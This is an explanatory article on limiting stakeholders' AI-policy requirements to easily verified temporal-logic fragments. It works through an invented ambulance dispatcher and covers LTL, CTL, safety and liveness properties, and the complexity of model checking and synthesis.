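# Limiting stakeholders to easily checked requirements: what it saves in verifying an AI policy and what it shuts out

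## What does it mean to limit what parties may require of an AI policy?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its written requirements. Engineers already use it for aircraft controllers and medical-device software, where relying on tests that might miss a fault is not good enough. Some AI safety researchers also want to apply it to AI systems. Before such a system acts in the world, someone would prove that its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, meets a list of requirements.

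When a system affects many people, many of them have reason to want a say in what it must do. A union, a hospital and a privacy group may each want something different, and one may raise a concern the others haven't thought about. Each requirement adds to the work of proving that the system complies, and how much it adds depends heavily on the logic in which it is written. One way to limit this work is to accept only requirements that can be written in a restricted logic with fast checking methods. But this makes some requirements impossible to state, and that may hurt some parties more than others.

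Nobody appears to have tried such a scheme on real stakeholders, so the arguments for and against it have to come from neighbouring fields: the theory of verification, games with many players, social choice (the study of how groups combine their preferences), and the history of other languages that designers restricted for speed.

### World model, specification and verifier

The setting comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. The paper calls an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that provides evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification,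 provided the world model is right.

Suppose, as a running example, that an AI system dispatches ambulances for a city and the surrounding countryside. Its world model covers where the crews are, how long each has been on duty, which calls are waiting and how traffic moves. Its actions include sending a crew to a call, posting a crew on standby in a district and choosing a hospital for a patient.

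The paper's appendix gives exact definitions. A policy is a function from everything the system has observed and done so far to a probability distribution over its next action. A world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It can return a set because some probabilities are too uncertain to state as a single number. If nobody knows how often a frightened caller will hang up, the model can include several patterns of behaviour, and the verifier then has to check the requirement against each. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy π and world model m a value ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system passes if the result is within a permissible range.

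All such guarantees are relative to the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of how errors in the model weaken them. Suppose a requirement covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets the requirement in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 per cent for a hundred steps and about 37 per cent for a thousand. A flawless proof about the distant future can therefore give rather weak assurance, whatever logic the requirement uses.

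The paper only briefly discusses who should choose the specification. The specification encodes society's criteria for risk, and these "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, took up this idea in a £59 million programme. Its 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for work that included ways for diverse stakeholders to deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risk. It also asked for bargaining methods to handle differences that deliberation could not resolve.

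By May 2026 the programme had moved £18 million from training AI models to building mathematical tools, partly because AI had advanced faster than expected. It had also stopped counting on an early international agreement about how to gate powerful AI. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's director, Ammann, still lists stakeholders' deliberation and bargaining over specifications among the open problems. Ammann says these matter because, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to be able to read and audit both.

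Neither ARIA document proposes restricting the language. The programme instead includes research on how to widen the range of systems and requirements that formal methods can handle, and Ammann expects specifications to include probabilistic claims about behaviour over time and comparisons with what would have happened had the system done nothing. Restricting the language is a bet that such specifications will remain too hard to verify, at least when many parties submit requirements at once.

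### How ambitious a specification can be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of writing specifications from level 0 to level 7 by how much safety each would bring if it succeeded. At level 0 there is no specification. At level 1 a pool of human judges relies on intuition, and at level 2 a black-box AI system interprets a text in ordinary language. Formal content first appears at level 3, where people write limited properties by hand that are fairly easy to formalise. At level 4 the top layer is logic, but trained neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts. At level 5 AI assembles a specification from parts that humans have audited. At level 6 people again write the specification by hand, but it covers comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalise. Level 7 is a complete encoding of everything humans might want, in every context.

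A restricted language would keep most submissions near level 3. The match is only rough, because level 3 concerns how easy a property is to write down, not how easy it is to check, and a requirement that takes one line to write can be very hard to verify. Many level 3 requirements together do not amount to level 6, because adding more formulas in the same language will not cover a concern that the language cannot express.

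The framework itself allows a wide range of logics, including probabilistic temporal logics, causal and counterfactual questions, and hyperproperties, which are requirements on a set of runs taken together. Equal treatment of two patients is a hyperproperty because no single run can settle it. Dalrymple and colleagues do rule out specifications that score the world on a scale with no upper limit. They argue that a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely so that the pressure to optimise can stop, a reason unrelated to the difficulty of proof.

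They use "safety" to mean the most important requirements of correct behaviour, whatever their form. The term is much narrower in formal methods, where a safety property is a requirement whose every violation shows up after finitely many steps. Below, "safety property" always has this narrower sense.

### Traces and temporal logic

To state a requirement exactly, we first need a way to write down what the system does. A state is the set of basic statements that are true at a given moment, such as "a call is waiting" or "crew 4 is at base". A trace is one complete run of the system, written as the sequence of states it passes through: a call is waiting, then a crew is on the road, then the crew is at the scene, and so on. Traces are usually infinite because a dispatch service has no planned end.

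Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a language for stating what must hold along every trace. In 1977, the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it for checking programs. It adds operators for time to the ordinary logical connectives (not, and, or, if–then).

| Operator | When it holds | Example for the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| X p (next) | p holds in the next state | X(crew confirms): the crew confirms at the next step |
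| G p (always) | p holds now and in every later state | G(radio on): the radio never goes off |
| F p (eventually) | p holds now or in some later state | F(crew refuels): the crew refuels at some point |
| p U q (until) | q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that | (siren on) U (crew arrives): the siren stays on until the crew arrives, and the crew does arrive |

Two of the four operators, X and U, would be enough. *Spectra* (2019), which describes a specification language for reactive systems (systems that keep responding to their surroundings), builds LTL from these two and the ordinary connectives. F p is then short for "true U p", and G p is short for "not F not p".

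Most of what the logic can express comes from putting one operator inside another. *An introduction to model checking* gives the example of a lift that must eventually serve every request for the first floor. This requirement has the form G(request → F(lift at floor 1)), which means that whenever there is a request, the lift is at floor 1 at that moment or later. The order of nesting matters. A lamp that blinks for ever satisfies G F(lamp on), since at every moment there is still a time to come when the lamp is on. But it fails F G(lamp on), which requires the lamp to stay on from some moment onward.

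A fragment is a part of a logic, obtained by forbidding some operators or some ways of combining them. If a rule forbids G, F and U and leaves only X and the ordinary connectives, a formula can describe only as many steps ahead as it has X's nested inside one another. That fragment can express "the crew confirms within two steps" but not "the crew confirms at some point".

Two tasks use these formulas. In model checking, the policy already exists, and an algorithm decides whether it satisfies the formula. *Live Synthesis* (2021) describes this as an inclusion test, in which every trace the system can produce must be among the traces that satisfy the formula. To check G(radio on) for the dispatcher, the algorithm searches the runs the policy can produce in the world model for one in which the radio is off. If no such run exists, the policy satisfies the formula, and ψ(π, m) in the guaranteed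 safe framework is 1. Otherwise, it is 0.

A synthesis algorithm starts without a policy and must construct one that meets the formula whatever the environment does, or show that none exists. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) divides the basic statements into inputs, which the environment controls, and outputs, which the system controls. One small machine in that paper shares a resource between two clients by granting it to one until the other requests it, then switching immediately. A synthesis tool for the dispatcher would treat calls and traffic as inputs and orders to crews as outputs.

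### The proposal

Under this scheme, somebody first chooses a world model and a fragment of a logic. Each party may then submit any formulas in the fragment, and the policy must satisfy all the parties' formulas together. If no formula in the fragment is equivalent to a party's demand, the party can drop the demand or submit the closest formula the fragment contains.

Three fragments are the most common candidates. The first allows only safety properties in the narrow sense. The second limits how many steps ahead a requirement may refer to, which is called a bounded horizon. The third is GR(1), or generalized reactivity of rank 1, which allows formulas of the form "if certain assumptions keep being met, certain guarantees keep being met".

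A limit on requirements can exclude a formula in two ways. The formula may break a rule about form even though the fragment contains another formula with the same meaning, in which case it can be rewritten. Or the fragment may contain no formula that picks out the same traces, so rewriting cannot help. Only the second, more serious kind of exclusion reduces expressiveness, which is the range of requirements a language can state. A party without a logician on staff may see little difference between the two.

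The scheme also differs from the bargaining that ARIA asked for, in which a party with an awkward preference still has some influence on the result. Under the scheme, every accepted requirement must be met in full, and a demand that cannot be expressed in the language has no influence.

### Seven demands on an ambulance dispatcher

Seven parties, all of them as invented as the dispatcher, have a right to submit requirements. In plain English they ask for the following.

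1. The crew union: the dispatcher never sends out a crew that has already been on duty for 12 hours.
2. Residents: every urgent call eventually gets an ambulance.
3. An outlying district: if crews keep returning to base, each district keeps getting a standby crew.
4. The hospital: the destination plan, which fixes where patients go, eventually settles for good.
5. A privacy group: the public log of ambulance movements does not depend on any patient's diagnosis.
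6. An equality body: the average waits of two groups of residents stay within a set margin of each other.
7. A patient advocate: a caller can always still reach a human.

These seven demands are ordinary and could all come up at a single public meeting. Several look alike in English but will turn out to differ in logic. The union and the privacy group both seem to want a plain ban. Residents and the hospital both use the word "eventually". The outlying district and the equality body both want a fair share. Residents and the patient advocate each want a promise that covers every caller, and "every" and "always" look as if they call for the same operator.

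There is decent evidence that both people and machines make mistakes here. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who had met LTL before, most of them in formal methods. Students got 47 per cent of their answers wrong when translating English sentences into formulas, and researchers got 28 per cent wrong. Both groups did better when translating formulas into English, with error rates of 23 to 24 per cent for students and 15 per cent for researchers. The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out a G, so that a rule meant to apply at all times applied only at a single moment.

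Language models also make mistakes when translating requirements into logic. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which tested a translation tool on aerospace requirements, found that engineers often leave the timing of an action unstated, and that models then tend to use F ("eventually"), which sets no deadline. The residents' demand could be mistranslated in the same way, because someone who says "eventually" at a public meeting may well mean "within a quarter of an hour".

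Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave fifteen requirements from real software documents to six models, five times each, and graded the 450 formulas by hand. The best model was right at the first attempt 83 per cent of the time. Length was a poor guide to difficulty. The models did well on one requirement with many clauses because its structure was explicit, but badly on short ones about permission, exclusion or roles. A rule that allowed a manual override except under two conditions was translated correctly in 17 per cent of first attempts. The typical wrong formula permitted the override when neither condition held but did not forbid it when one did. Fifteen requirements is a small sample, and newer models have overtaken the six in the study, so the scores will go out of date sooner than the pattern of errors. The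 patient advocate's demand, which uses "can", closely resembles the requirements that the models got wrong.

People are also poor judges of what a formal language cannot express. In the first round of their study, Greenman and colleagues recorded four answers claiming that an English sentence had no translation into LTL, and all four were wrong. In the second round, participants made three more such claims about sentences the researchers had chosen because LTL could express them. The numbers are tiny, but they are a reason to expect that if the clerk tells the hospital its demand lies outside the fragment, the hospital will probably have to take the clerk's word for it.

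## What makes a requirement cheap or expensive to check?

The argument for rejecting the hospital's demand is that a narrower language saves work, but how much it saves depends on the task. Model checking a finished policy and synthesising a new one take very different amounts of computation. A third task arises if the parties control parts of the system and pursue their own interests, for instance if the hospital can refuse patients. The task is then to find an outcome that no party could improve for itself by changing its own behaviour.

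Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how fast the cost grows with the size of the input, n.

| Class | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm needs time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² | Model checking for CTL, a rival of LTL |
| NP | An algorithm can confirm a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer | Finding a run in which every event on a list happens at some point |
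| PSPACE | An algorithm needs only polynomial memory, but may need exponential time | Model checking for LTL |
| 2EXPTIME | An algorithm may need time of the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ | Synthesis for LTL |

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has proved that P, NP and PSPACE differ, but every known algorithm for an NP-hard or PSPACE-hard problem takes more than polynomial time in the worst case.

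### Checking a finished policy, step by step

The standard method for checking an LTL requirement searches for a run that breaks it. Vardi's 2025 lecture *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic* outlines this method, which he and Pierre Wolper developed in the 1980s. The residents' demand at a single address, for example, can be written as G(call → F(ambulance)).

The algorithm first negates the formula. The result, F(call ∧ G(no ambulance)), describes exactly the runs residents want to rule out, in which a call comes in and no ambulance ever arrives.

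It then turns the negated formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads a trace one state at a time. This one has two modes, "watching" and "stranded". It starts in "watching" and may stay there whatever it reads. When it reads a call with no ambulance present, it may switch to "stranded", where it can remain only while no ambulance arrives. The automaton accepts a trace if some way of reading it visits "stranded" infinitely often. An automaton with this acceptance rule is called a Büchi automaton.

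Next, the algorithm combines the automaton with the system, which is the graph of everything that can happen when the policy runs in the world model. Each node of the combined graph pairs a system state with an automaton mode.

The last step is to search for an accepting cycle, which is a loop from a stranded node back to itself, along with a path to that node from the start. This is enough because the graph is finite, so a run that visits "stranded" infinitely often must return to some stranded node. If the search finds both, the path and loop show a specific run in which a caller waits forever. If it doesn't, every run meets the demand.

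The search takes time proportional to the size of the combined graph. A formula of length n gives an automaton with at most 2^O(n) states, where O(n) means "at most some constant times n". Checking a system with m transitions therefore takes m · 2^O(n) time, which grows linearly with the size of the system and exponentially with the length of the formula.

Suppose the system has a million transitions and the constant is 1. The residents' formula has length 5, counting each operator and each basic statement once, so the bound is 2⁵ × 1,000,000, or 32 million steps. For a formula of length 20, the bound is about a trillion steps. At ten million steps a second, the residents' formula takes about three seconds to check and the longer one about 29 hours.

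These figures are upper bounds, and real formulas often stay far below them. The residents' automaton has two modes and three kinds of move, so the combined graph has at most three million transitions. The verifier can check each party's formula separately, since a policy that meets every formula on its own meets them all together. The total work is then the sum of the separate checks, whereas joining the formulas into one would put their combined length in the exponent.

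### What fewer operators save

Removing some of LTL's temporal operators can still leave it hard to check. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke studied such restrictions in 1985. Demri and Schnoebelen (2002), in *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases*, report their results. Model checking is PSPACE-complete with U alone or with F and X together, and still NP-complete with F alone.

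These results are about whether some run satisfies a formula, while verifying a policy means checking whether every run does. A requirement fails exactly when some run satisfies its negation, so the NP-complete problem here is checking for a violation.

Demri and Schnoebelen tested a common explanation for why LTL checkers work in practice despite such results, which is that real formulas are simple and seldom nest temporal operators more than two deep, or three when fairness is involved. They limited the depth of nesting and the number of different basic statements. With U, the problem is PSPACE-complete even when nesting is limited to a depth of two. It is also PSPACE-complete with only two basic statements, because a system can encode many statements as patterns of two over time. With F and X, any fixed limit on nesting brings the problem down to NP-complete, which is still intractable.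 Only limiting both nesting and the number of basic statements made checking tractable for every set of operators they considered. They concluded that several natural notions of simplicity do not explain why the checkers work in practice.

Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues (2008), in *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL*, restricted the ordinary connectives as well, which did yield tractable fragments. They classified almost every combination of temporal operators and connectives, leaving open only some cases built on "exclusive or". Each combination they classified is either NP-hard or very easy, well inside P. Their results are again about finding a run, so the table below inverts them to show what a party could submit. In every row, parties may also use any condition on a single state, such as "no crew over 12 hours is on a call".

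| What parties may combine | Example | Finding a violation |
|---|---|---|
| always, eventually, "and" | G(radio on) ∧ F(crew refuels) | tractable |
| always, next, "and" | G(radio on) ∧ X(crew confirms) | tractable |
| always, "or" | G(station 1 staffed) ∨ G(station 2 staffed) ∨ … | NP-hard |
| eventually, next, "and" | F(crew at base ∧ X(crew refuels)) | NP-hard |

The requirement in the third row is hard to check, though it looks simple. It says that in every run at least one station on a list is staffed throughout. To find a violation, the verifier must find a single run in which every station is empty at some time, though not necessarily at the same time. *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL*, a set of lecture slides by the paper's co-author Vollmer, sketches why this is hard. A system might pass a row of forks, turning left or right at each. Every branch carries some labels,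 and the question is whether one run can collect them all. Thirty forks need only about sixty branch states, but they allow more than a billion routes. Each fork can stand for setting a variable to true or false, and each label for a clause that the choice satisfies, so a run that collects every label solves a logic puzzle of a kind that is NP-complete.

The station requirement is also a safety property, because any violation is complete as soon as every station on the list has been empty at least once. A rule that accepted only safety properties would therefore allow it. Checking it is manageable while the list is short, since the verifier can record which stations have already been empty. This multiplies the number of system states by at most 2ᵏ for k stations, or 1,024 for ten.

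A small change in a requirement's meaning can make it much easier to check. Emerson and Lei (1985), in *Modalities for Model Checking*, point out that finding a run in which each of several events happens at least once is NP-hard, but that linear time is enough if each event must happen infinitely often. In the first case, choosing one branch may permanently rule out an event that lies on another. In the second, the run must end up in a part of the graph where it can circulate forever, so the algorithm only has to find a reachable region that contains every event and whose states can all reach one another. The GR(1) fragment uses such "infinitely often" conditions.

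The residents' formula falls outside both tractable rows of the table. "If there is a call, an ambulance eventually comes" means "there is no call, or an ambulance eventually comes", and that "or" joins a condition on the present to a condition on the future. Yet this formula needs only a two-mode automaton. A fragment's complexity class describes how hard its hardest formulas become to check as they grow longer, so it is a poor guide to how hard the one short formula a party submits is to check.

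### Does a logic with a better bound help?

The longest dispute about restricted logics is over CTL (computation tree logic). LTL describes single runs, while CTL describes the tree of possible futures branching from each state. CTL adds two quantifiers, A for "in every future" and E for "in some future", and each must come directly before a single temporal operator. The patient advocate's demand is written AG EF(human), meaning that at every point in every future, some future remains in which the caller reaches a human.

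A CTL checker works outwards from the innermost part of the formula. To check the advocate's requirement, it marks every state in which the caller is talking to a human, then every state from which some path leads to a marked one, and then checks that every reachable state is marked. Each part of the formula needs roughly one pass over the graph, so the total time is proportional to m × n. With a million transitions and a formula of length 20, that is about 20 million steps, compared with a trillion under the LTL bound.

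Restricting CTL further does little to make checking easier. Beyersdorff, Meier and colleagues (2011) found in *Model Checking CTL Is Almost Always Inherently Sequential* that checking remains P-complete for all but a few weak fragments, so spreading the work over many processors is unlikely to speed it up much.

CTL has a better bound but different gaps. It cannot express strong fairness, the requirement that if something keeps being possible, it keeps happening. The outlying district's demand has this form: if crews keep returning to base, each district must keep getting a standby crew. Choosing CTL for its speed would therefore allow the patient advocate's requirement but exclude the district's.

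Vardi (1998), in *Linear vs. Branching Time*, argued that CTL's computational advantage is "perhaps illusory". He compared the two approaches across many verification settings and concluded that linear-time verification is no harder, and often easier. The station requirement shows how a better bound can mislead. CTL can describe a run in which two stations are each empty at some time by listing both orders, station 1 and later station 2 or the reverse. For ten stations, it would have to list more than 3.6 million orders. Checking still takes time linear in the length of the formula, but the formula is now enormous. The restriction has moved the work from the verifier to whoever writes the requirement. The residents' demand is short in both logics, and its LTL automaton is so small that CTL has almost no advantage.

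Emerson and Lei, who favored branching time, also rejected a simple choice between speed and expressiveness. They proved that CTL*, a logic containing both LTL and CTL, is essentially no harder to check than LTL. They thought the important question was which linear-time formulas may follow an A or an E. Industry largely settled on linear time. According to Vardi's lecture, the hardware industry's standard language, PSL, extends LTL with regular expressions and some hardware features rather than restricting it. Clarke, who had helped invent CTL, wrote in a 2009 email that he no longer wanted to be considered a proponent of branching time.

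### The size of the system often matters more

Orna Lichtenstein and Amir Pnueli gave an older reply to worries about LTL's exponential bound. They argued, as Emerson and Lei report it, that specifications are short in practice while systems are huge, so what matters is how checking time grows with the size of the system. LTL checking scales well with system size.

In *A Parametric Analysis of the State Explosion Problem in Model Checking*, Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen trace the state explosion problem, in which the number of states becomes huge, to systems described as combinations of smaller ones running together. Suppose an ambulance crew can be at base, on the road, at the scene, carrying a patient, at the hospital or off duty. One crew has six states, ten crews have about 60 million combinations, and twenty have nearly four quadrillion, not counting traffic or waiting calls. Each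 extra crew can multiply the number of states by six, so two can multiply the work of checking by up to 36, which is more than the worst-case factor of 32 for a formula of length 5.

A requirement can also enlarge the world model. The crew union's ban on sending out anyone who has been on duty for 12 hours is about as simple as a formula can be, but checking it requires tracking time on duty. Tracking it in quarter-hours multiplies the number of states by about 48 for each crew whose hours the model tracks, an increase that can't be seen from the form of the formula.

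Modern tools reduce the problem with symbolic methods, developed around 1990, which represent large sets of states by compact formulas instead of listing them. These methods can handle more than 10²⁰ states if the system is regular enough. How well they work depends mainly on the system's structure, and restricting the logic for requirements does little to change that.

For a single fixed policy, restricting the logic may save little computation. If every party's formula is short, even full LTL multiplies the work by a modest factor, while the world model can grow by many orders of magnitude. A limit on formula length would control that factor without forbidding any operator. For a formula of ten symbols and a constant of 1, the factor is at most 1,024. The argument fails if parties submit very long formulas or need properties outside LTL, such as the privacy group's comparison between runs.

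### Constructing a policy is another matter

*The Reactive Synthesis Competition* (Jacobs and Bloem, 2016) describes synthesis as an infinite game between the system and its environment, in which a policy is a winning strategy. For full linear temporal logic (LTL), the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the formula. Several fragments, including GR(1), need only single exponential time.

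One source of the extra exponential is guessing. The two-mode automaton for stranded callers could guess which call would never get an ambulance, because model checking only tests whether some correct guess exists. A policy has to act before the environment's behavior is revealed, so it cannot rely on guesses about the future. The classical algorithms therefore convert the automaton into one that never guesses, which can make an already exponential automaton exponentially larger again.

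With constants of 1, a formula of length 5 gives a single exponential of 32 and a double exponential of about 4.3 billion. At length 20, the single exponential is about a million and the double exponential has more than 315,000 digits. Because the problem is complete for 2EXPTIME, every algorithm for it has double exponential growth on some inputs. A restriction that removes one exponential can therefore determine whether synthesis is feasible.

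Jacobs and Bloem write that synthesis was long impractical because of the computation it needs in the worst case, and that newer methods address this by either restricting the language or searching more cleverly. Bounded synthesis, an example of the second approach, looks for small policies first and raises the size limit step by step. It works well if a small policy exists, even when the formula lies outside every fast fragment.

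Their competition also provides some data on checking. In 2016, tools had an hour to solve each problem, and the organisers then gave model checkers up to another hour to verify each solution. In the track for full LTL, the checkers verified every solution from two of the three tools, but 20 of 153 checks were inconclusive for the third. In the track limited to safety properties, the checkers could not verify 14 of about 400 solutions that came without supporting evidence. The tracks used different problems and tools, so this is not a controlled comparison, and the rates are too old to describe today's software. Still, the results fit the theory, because easy checks were possible in full LTL and were not guaranteed in the simpler logic.

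Extra evidence from the tools made a clearer difference. In the safety track, a tool could submit its solution with a winning region, which is a set of states from which the system can always avoid a violation. A checker can then confirm that the system starts inside the region and that no single step leads out of it, which is far easier than exploring whole runs. Of almost 1,000 solutions submitted this way, only three remained unverified.

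How much work a restricted language saves in verifying an AI system therefore depends on where the policy comes from. A developer who trains the ambulance dispatcher and then has it verified needs only model checking until a check fails. The counterexample shows one run that goes wrong, but not whether any policy could satisfy all seven parties. Deciding whether such a policy exists is the realizability problem, which for full LTL is as hard as synthesis. The developer can keep retraining and checking, but repeated failures would not prove that the parties' demands are incompatible.

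## What can parties demand if they may only forbid events or set deadlines?

One simple restriction would let parties only forbid events or set deadlines. The crew union could submit its demand about 12-hour shifts unchanged. The residents' demand that "every urgent call eventually gets an ambulance" would be excluded, because it neither forbids an event nor sets a deadline. How much verification work the restriction saves depends on what a party may write in a prohibition.

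### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

If the dispatcher sends out a crew that is in its thirteenth hour on duty, nothing that happens afterwards can undo the breach. The run up to that moment is a bad prefix, meaning a finite beginning of a trace that violates the requirement however the trace continues. A requirement is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. It is a liveness property if it has no bad prefixes, so that every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. The residents' demand is a liveness property. However long a caller has waited, an ambulance may still come, so nobody can prove from the record so far that the dispatcher has violated the demand.

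Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, credit the computer scientist Leslie Lamport with introducing the terms "safety" and "liveness" and first defining safety formally. In 1985, Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider defined liveness formally. They also proved that every trace property, a requirement that each trace meets or fails on its own, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

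To prove this, take any requirement P. Let S be the set of traces with no bad prefix for P, and let L be the set of traces that either satisfy P or have a bad prefix. A trace in both sets has no bad prefix, so it must satisfy P. S is a safety property because any trace outside it starts with a bad prefix, and every continuation of that prefix is also outside S. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If the beginning is a bad prefix, all its continuations are in L; otherwise, some continuation satisfies P and is therefore in L.

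For example, "the siren stays on until the crew arrives, and the crew does arrive" splits into a ban on switching the siren off early and a promise that the crew arrives. If the language allows only safety properties, a party can still submit the safety half of its demand. The union keeps its whole demand this way, but residents lose all of theirs, because no finite sequence of events makes their demand impossible to satisfy, and so every trace satisfies its safety half. The same happens to the hospital's demand for a destination plan that eventually settles and the outlying district's demand for a standby crew that keeps returning. The district would need a language that can express recurring guarantees.

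### Why invariants are cheap

An invariant is a requirement of the form G(p), where p is a condition on a single state. If the state records how long each crew has been on duty, the union's demand is the invariant that, in every state, no departing crew has been on duty for 12 hours.

To look for a violation, the verifier only has to check whether the system can reach a bad state, meaning one in which p fails. It starts with the initial states and repeatedly adds every state reachable in one more step, until it finds a bad state or no new states appear. *The Safety Fragment of Temporal Logics on Infinite Sequences* (Geatti and Montanari, 2023) also describes the reverse search, which starts from the bad states and works back towards the initial ones. Either way, the verifier needs to examine each transition only once. A longer condition takes longer to evaluate in each state, but the checking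 time no longer grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

Checking a general LTL formula also requires a search for cycles. This is only slightly harder than a search for bad states if the verifier lists states one at a time, but the gap is wider for symbolic methods. Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, explain that a symbolic search for cycles must nest one repeated computation inside another and is often infeasible, whereas a search for bad states needs no nesting. The search for bad states also produces a finite run as its counterexample, which people usually find easier to understand than a run that loops forever.

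The two kinds of property also need different proofs. A proof of an invariant can take the same form as the winning regions in the synthesis competition, and an expert hired by the union could check it one step at a time. A proof of a liveness property typically needs a measure that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever, such as the distance between an ambulance and its caller.

Safety properties are also useful after the proof, because a monitor can check them while the system runs. Geatti and Montanari recommend monitoring where a system is too complex to model check or is partly hidden from view. A monitor reads the real trace, so it can catch violations that the verifier missed because the world model was wrong. Kupferman and Vardi describe a procedure that returns "fail", "pass" or "undetermined", in time proportional to the length of the run times the length of the formula. For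 the union's demand, it returns "fail" only once an overtired crew is already on the road. For the residents' demand, it can only return "undetermined".

### Safety formulas in general are not cheap

Among safety properties, invariants are easy to verify. But safety formulas in general are as hard to check in the worst case as full LTL, when difficulty is measured by the length of the formula.

A system that can produce every possible trace satisfies a formula only if the formula is true of all traces. Model checking is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether a formula is always true, as *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) explains. *Complexity of Safety and coSafety Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2023) shows that deciding this is PSPACE-complete for safety formulas, just as it is for full LTL.

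Kupferman and Vardi found a further difficulty in building automata that recognise bad prefixes. To adapt their construction to the dispatcher, suppose every call gets a reference code of ten binary digits, and a rule requires the first code after a restart to be previously unused. If the service has already used all 1,024 codes when it restarts, a violation is inevitable, although it has not happened yet. An automaton that recognises every bad prefix must detect this, so it has to record exactly which codes have appeared. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets of used codes, a number with 309 digits. In general, the size of such automata can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

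A verifier needs to catch only one bad prefix in each violating trace, and here it can wait until a code repeats. Kupferman and Vardi show that for natural safety formulas this takes an automaton no larger than the usual one for LTL. The verifier avoids searching for cycles, but the automaton can still be exponential in the length of the formula.

Somebody also has to decide which submissions count as safety properties. For an arbitrary LTL formula, this is a PSPACE-complete problem. A clerk could instead check the formula's form, by moving every "not" inwards until it applies only to basic statements and then accepting the formula if its only temporal operators are X, G and R (release). The formula p R q requires q to hold up to and including the first moment when p holds, or for ever if p never does. Some formulas that express safety properties fail this test, but every safety property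 that LTL can express has an equivalent formula that passes, so the parties lose only the ability to demand liveness properties.

The form of a formula matters even more for checking whether any policy could comply with it. In the table, EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in single exponential time. The synthesis results come from Artale and colleagues, except the one for "next" alone, which comes from *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments* (Arteche and Hermo, 2021). The first row describes how the computation required grows with the size of the model, and the complexity classes in the other rows describe how it grows with the length of the formula.

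| What a party may write | Example | Checking a finished policy | Deciding whether any policy can comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "always" before a condition on one state | G(radio on) | one search of the reachable states | linear time |
| "next" only | X X(crew confirms) | a search of the first few steps | PSPACE-complete |
| "always" and "next", with "and" and "or" | G(call → X(crew confirms)) | NP-hard | EXPTIME-complete |
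| "always" before a statement about the past | G(crew leaves → there has been a call) | PSPACE-hard | EXPTIME-complete |
| "next", "always" and "release" | (crew arrives) R (siren on) | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| full LTL | G(call → F(ambulance)) | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

Synthesis takes exponentially less time for formulas about the past than for formulas with "release", even though both can express exactly the same properties. At any moment the past is already settled, so an automaton can track it without guessing. However, Artale and colleagues suspect that some properties need exponentially longer formulas when written about the past, though this is still an open question. Arteche and Hermo argued that single exponential time is enough for all safety formulas but, according to Artale and colleagues, have since acknowledged a flaw in their article.

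Allowing any safety property therefore guarantees a much smaller reduction in the work of synthesis than allowing only invariants. If the aim is to reduce that work, the rule has to specify the form a requirement may take.

### Doing nothing satisfies every prohibition

A prohibition on actions has the form "never do this when that is the case", so a system can violate it only by acting. A dispatcher that never sends anyone anywhere therefore satisfies the union's demand and every other prohibition of this form. Similarly, the lift in *An introduction to model checking* must never leave the range of legal floors or pass a floor where somebody is waiting, and a lift that never moves meets both requirements.

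Artale and colleagues prove that if any finite run satisfies a safety requirement, then some run only one state long satisfies it too. A system that is free to stop can therefore meet all its safety requirements by stopping immediately, provided they are consistent at the start.

Few developers would deliver a dispatcher that does nothing. A more realistic worry is one that serves the city well but never sends an ambulance to one remote village. If the parties may submit only prohibitions on actions, the village's residents cannot require the dispatcher to send them ambulances, and it passes verification.

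But safety properties can also forbid states of the world. For example, an idle dispatcher violates the property "no caller has been waiting for more than 15 minutes." So a language limited to safety properties can require action, as long as somebody sets a deadline.

### What a deadline costs

If each step of the model is one minute, residents could ask that an ambulance arrive within k minutes of every call. This is a safety property, because a call followed by k minutes without an ambulance is a bad prefix. *A Tableau Method for the Realizability and Synthesis of Reactive Safety Specifications* (Hermo, Lucio and Sánchez, 2022) uses operators with limits of this kind and proves that each violation shows up within the number of steps the formula looks ahead.

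LTL has no operator for "within k steps", but a party can write the deadline out with X:

G(call → (ambulance ∨ X(ambulance ∨ X(ambulance ∨ …))))

Each extra minute adds three symbols, so the whole formula has 3k + 4 symbols. The alternative is to add a counter to the model. The counter is 0 when nobody at the address is waiting, and otherwise counts the minutes without an ambulance since the oldest unanswered call, including the minute of the call. The deadline then becomes the invariant that the counter never exceeds k. A counter from 0 to k has k + 1 values, so it takes about log₂ k bits.

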